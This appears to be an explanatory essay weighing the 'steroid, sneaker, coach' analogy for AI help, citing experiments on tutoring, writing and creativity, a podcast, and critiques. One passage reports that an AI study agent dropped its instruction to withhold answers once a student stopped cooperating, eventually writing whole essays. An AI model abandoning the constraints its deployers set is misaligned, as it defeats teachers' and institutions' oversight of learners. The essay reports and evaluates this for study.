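| Setting | What the AI supplied | What practice rewarded | Last unaided test | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish school, plain chatbot | Full answers | Correct answers, for a grade | Same session | Steroid |
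| Turkish school, tutor | Hints | Correct answers, for a grade | Same session | Sneaker |
| Cover letters | A finished rewrite | Preparing for a paid test | One day later | Coach |
| Software engineers | Whatever they asked for | Speed | Same session | Steroid, with little boost |
| Middle schools, three-in-a-row rule | Hints and guided corrections | Solving the next question | One week later | Coach, on weak evidence |

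Trying before getting help is useful but not essential. Of the studies here, only the authors' own mathematics study randomized whether people tried before or after getting help, and trying first helped. But people who only looked at a finished letter learned from it without first trying to write it themselves, and the two engineers with the highest quiz scores let the AI write the code first.

Hints aren't always better than full answers either. The Turkish tutor did less harm than the plain chatbot, but it had the correct solutions as well as giving hints, so the hints alone may not explain the difference. People seem to learn from a full answer when it shows them how to do the next task. That would explain why finished letters helped, and why worked explanations helped in the authors' study while bare answers did not. Code should fall somewhere in between, since people see its method only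 if they read it.

How people use the help probably matters more than either, but the evidence is mostly correlational. Fan describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI harmed later unaided performance, mainly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. In the logic puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People who find a task hard are more likely to ask for the answer, so some of these gaps would have existed without AI.

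Whether AI acts as a steroid or a coach may depend on what people are rewarded for, which is easier to change than their habits. The two clearest steroid results come from experiments that rewarded people for getting the work done, and the clearest coach result comes from one that paid them for what they could do afterwards. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the rewards caused the difference. The three-in-a-row rule came closest to testing this, because it gave randomly chosen students a reason to understand their mistakes. The tutor seemed to help only when that rule was in place.

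Short delays before testing did not erase the advantages. The letter writers kept all of theirs for a day, and the students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment kept part of theirs for a week. Nobody tested the Turkish students or the engineers again, so their losses could have faded or grown. Of the studies here, only the colonoscopy and ALEKS studies cover months or years of ordinary use, and neither randomly assigned a group to go without AI.

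## Who has used the analogy, and what has been said against it?

Few people seem to have used the analogy, and many of them are its authors or have worked with them. Hofman opened his January 2024 talk with it, before describing the car-buying and mathematics experiments. *Coach not crutch*, the cover-letter study by Lira and colleagues, also uses the word "coach" and shares an author, Goldstein, with the essay. But it contrasts a coach with a crutch and has no middle category, so the title alone is poor evidence that they borrowed from the essay.

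### An experiment with a coach

Kumar, Jordan and colleagues make the most substantial use of the analogy in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024). They describe all three categories and thank Hofman, Goldstein and Rothschild for the metaphor, "which inspired much of this work." Hofman gave feedback on the design, and Harsh Kumar, the first author, had already led the mathematics study with all three of them. The paper shows that the analogy can prompt new experiments, but these ties make it weak evidence of how widely the idea has spread.

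Kumar and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,100 people in total. Each person practised a task for several rounds, with one kind of AI help or with none, and then did the same kind of task alone. In one experiment, people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as flying a pair of trousers as a flag. Some saw seven ideas from the model GPT-4o, and others saw seven strategies for coming up with their own. In the other, people looked for a single word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". The model gave some people the answer and others guidance towards it.

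Kumar and colleagues call the strategies and the guidance "coach-like". On the word task, people who had practised with guidance did worse alone than people who had practised without AI. Those who had received answers showed no clear loss, although the difference between the answer and guidance groups could be due to chance. On the uses task, people who had seen strategies produced a narrower range of ideas as a group, both with the help and after it was removed. The ready-made ideas had no such lasting effect.

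So the help that looked like coaching seems to have done more harm than the help that looked like a steroid. Yet Kumar and colleagues conclude that creative tools "must be carefully designed to be coach-like". In the experiment, "coach" describes what the AI does, which is to guide people and hold back the answer, but Hofman and colleagues use the word for the effect on the person. By their definition, this guidance wasn't a coach.

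The experiment is also weak evidence against coaching. Its guidance was fixed text that people couldn't reply to, whereas the coach in the essay adapts to the learner. The guidance was longer than the answers, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that working through it may have tired people before the test.

The other uses are minor. Human–AI Coevolution, an online list of research, describes the draft by Hofman and colleagues as a "three-category framework" and gives it a one-sentence summary and a few keywords. Paul Allison, an educator who specialises in classroom technology, annotated the draft on the website Writing Partners in February and April 2025. He liked the metaphor but thought it was "complicated", because the right category may depend on who is using the tool. He also wanted to see classroom examples.

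### The same argument without the sports

Hofman made much the same case on Microsoft Research's *Ideas* podcast in April 2026, without mentioning steroids, sneakers or coaches. He said that AI is neither all good nor all bad, and that "how we design and use it really matters." He compared AI to social media, which companies built to maximise adoption and engagement. Those seemed the obvious goals, and decades later it is hard to work out which harms social media caused. He thinks AI companies could repeat the mistake by aiming only at speed.

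To avoid that, companies would have to measure what their products do to people. Hofman said that researchers can do this "somewhat well" in a laboratory or a small field trial, but that doing it at scale in a big company's products is a hard, unsolved problem. He expects the solution to combine automatically collected usage data with surveys. Usage data can show that someone finished a report in ten minutes, but not whether they could still write one alone. To learn that, a company would have to persuade some of its customers to work without the product for a while.

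Hofman also said that leaders need to make these effects part of product design, because staff are under so much pressure to build and release things. The 2023 essay is more optimistic about what designers could do, and says little about whether their employers would want them to do it.

The host, Microsoft's chief scientist Jaime Teevan, asked her guests which metaphors they use for AI. Hofman compared it to the interns and students in a research lab, who know a lot but don't get everything right. He finds it useful to ask how he would explain a task to "a very skilled but imperfect collaborator". This metaphor is about how to work with AI and check its output, whereas the sports analogy is about how using AI changes the person. The two are compatible, since a manager who delegates everything to an intern can also lose skills.

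Teevan wondered whether such a "slightly anthropomorphic metaphor limits our imagination". AI can do things that no colleague can, such as summarising what thousands of people have said, and a person looking for a better intern might never think to ask for that. Nobody on the podcast offered a better metaphor. Her doubt applies more to the coach than to the steroid or the sneaker, because an AI tutor doesn't have to keep limited hours or eventually stop coming, as a human coach does.

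There is some evidence that the choice of metaphor affects what people do. Jenna Butler, another guest, described interviews with pairs of software developers who worked on the same team and code, one of whom used AI heavily while the other didn't. The heavy users tended to see AI as a collaborator and tried again when it failed, while the others saw it as a tool with a fixed purpose and gave up sooner. The heavy users may have come to see AI that way because it had worked for them, so the interviews can't show whether the view or the success came first. Rebecca Janssen, the third guest, described an experiment that gave two groups different training. The group that learned to treat AI as a collaborator had a better experience and got different results, though she didn't say whether anyone became more skilled.

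### One tool, two writers

In his notes on the draft by Hofman and colleagues, Allison illustrates his objection with Grammarly, a program that corrects and improves writing. For him it might be a steroid, because it makes him look like a better writer than he is and doesn't teach him much. For someone with dysgraphia, a condition that makes writing difficult, he thinks it might be more like "a specially designed sneaker".

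Hofman and colleagues partly anticipate this in their draft, writing that a tool may be "beneficial in some settings, but detrimental in others". In their main example, though, a banker and a child use calculators for different tasks, whereas Allison's two writers could be working on the same assignment.

An unaided test can still distinguish the two cases if each writer's result is compared with how well they would have written after practising without the tool. Allison might have improved by fixing his own sentences, and he misses out on that improvement by using Grammarly. If years of practice would have done little for the other writer's spelling, she loses little by leaving it to the program.

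Experiments mostly report averages, which can hide differences between students. If a tool lowers the later unaided scores of half a class by ten points and raises those of the other half by ten, the average effect is zero. The tool then looks like a sneaker, although it isn't one for anyone in the class.

Lira and colleagues looked for such differences and found no sign that the benefit of practising with AI depended on people's age, education, motivation to learn or initial writing skill. That is reassuring about ordinary differences between adults, but they didn't report results for people with dysgraphia or similar conditions, where Allison's objection is strongest.

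Allison also asked, "How can we tell from the outside?" He suggests that people use the metaphor to assess themselves. This would be easy, but people are often wrong about how much they have learned. The Turkish students with the plain chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less. Lira and colleagues found the opposite error in people who had practised with AI, who thought they had learned about as much as the others but had learned more.

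The participants in the creativity research may have judged themselves more accurately. People who had received guidance did worse on the word task than people who had worked without AI, and afterward they lowered their ratings of their own creativity more than twice as much. But they also found the test harder, which could have lowered their ratings whatever the cause of the difficulty.

Self-assessment is probably more useful for deciding which skills to keep. Only the person using a tool knows what they want, and someone who never wants to write without Grammarly has little reason to care whether it is a steroid. But a teacher can't leave that decision entirely to a 13-year-old.

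### Students who don't want a coach

Even a well-designed coach helps only the people who use it. The draft suggests giving people options, so that "users who want more coaching can elect to receive it," but by 2026 Hofman had reason to doubt that many would. He cited surveys in which 80% of school teachers and 90% of students said they had used generative AI for schoolwork. He said that almost all the reporting shows people using general chatbots, and not necessarily in a learning mode, despite all the specialised educational products.

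Hofman's explanation is that students have little guidance on using AI constructively. He pointed to a training programme for teachers, run by the American Federation of Teachers with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Teevan replied that it is hard to give guidance on tools that will be different tomorrow. The essay had predicted that norms would emerge for AI as they did for calculators, but a calculator kept working the same way from one year to the next.

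A student may also open an AI coach and then refuse to be coached. Microsoft's Study and Learn agent, which schools can turn on for students as young as 13, asks questions and is supposed to withhold the answer. A former Microsoft education engineer tested the agent for a university and reported in *Microsoft's Study and Learn Whitepaper Review* (2026) that it stopped coaching once a student stopped cooperating, and would eventually write a whole essay. The university switched it off for every student and is now slowly restoring it for selected groups.

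Microsoft's white paper describes the agent's teaching principles as architectural constraints. The reviewer objects that they are only written instructions to a model whose training inclines it to finish whatever task it is given. Over nine rounds of evaluation, Microsoft kept adding instructions because the model repeatedly went back to doing the work itself. The evaluations used multi-turn conversations, but the learner in them cooperated.

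This is one person's test of the agent as Microsoft first released it, and the reviewer says Microsoft has since fixed much of the problem. The reviewer is also not neutral, because they build AI systems and want Microsoft to sell universities the underlying platform instead. But the finding fits the essay's remark about small variations on the same technology, since the variation here was a set of instructions, and a student who wanted to use the agent as a steroid could get around them.

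The reviewer doesn't think AI coaching is hopeless, and cites a randomised trial at Harvard in which a carefully structured GPT-4 tutor produced twice the learning gains of an active-learning class. The review also cites the education researcher Simon Buckingham Shum, who argues that for university students, getting round a study agent matters less than having the judgment to use AI well. The reviewer agrees about adults but thinks getting round the agent matters much more for a 13-year-old who hasn't developed that judgment.

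Another possible reply is to put the pressure to learn outside the chatbot, as the three-in-a-row rule did in the Tennessee trial.

More fundamentally, the reviewer doubts that the model can tell when withholding an answer will help a student, a problem that would remain even if the agent never gave in. Withholding an answer helps a student who knows enough to work it out, but it can demoralise one who doesn't, and it wastes the time of one who only needed a fact. A good teacher can usually tell these students apart. When users rated the agent out of five, "right level of support" scored 3.65, one of its two lowest marks. The reviewer concludes that the agent works best for confident students with solid foundations, who need it least, and worst for younger students who are behind, the group Microsoft most wants to help.

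Teachers also withdraw their help over time so that students learn to manage without it. An AI tutor available at any hour never has to do this. It could give excellent hints for years and still leave a student dependent on them, which would make it a sneaker at best.

### Giving teachers control

As a remedy, Hofman proposes giving teachers control over the AI their students use and letting them see what the students do with it. On the Microsoft Research podcast, he said he had built and tested such a system for his own teaching, and had worked with academic collaborators on randomised trials. He wants every teacher to have it soon, so that teachers aren't at the mercy of "whatever their students are doing with whatever tools". He gave no results from the trials.

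The proposal deals with several of the objections. A teacher could let a student with dysgraphia use full corrections and give the rest of the class hints. A teacher who can read the conversations would notice a student trying to get past the tutor's limits by asking repeatedly, and could step in where adding another instruction to the tutor might fail. The proposal also gives schools somebody to set the norms, which the essay did not.

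It would add to teachers' work, however. Thirty students can produce far more chatbot conversation in an evening than one teacher can read, so the system would have to summarise it or flag what matters, and it could make mistakes. The teacher would also still need to set unaided tests, and would control only the chatbot they provide. A student at home can open an ordinary one in another window, as most apparently do already.
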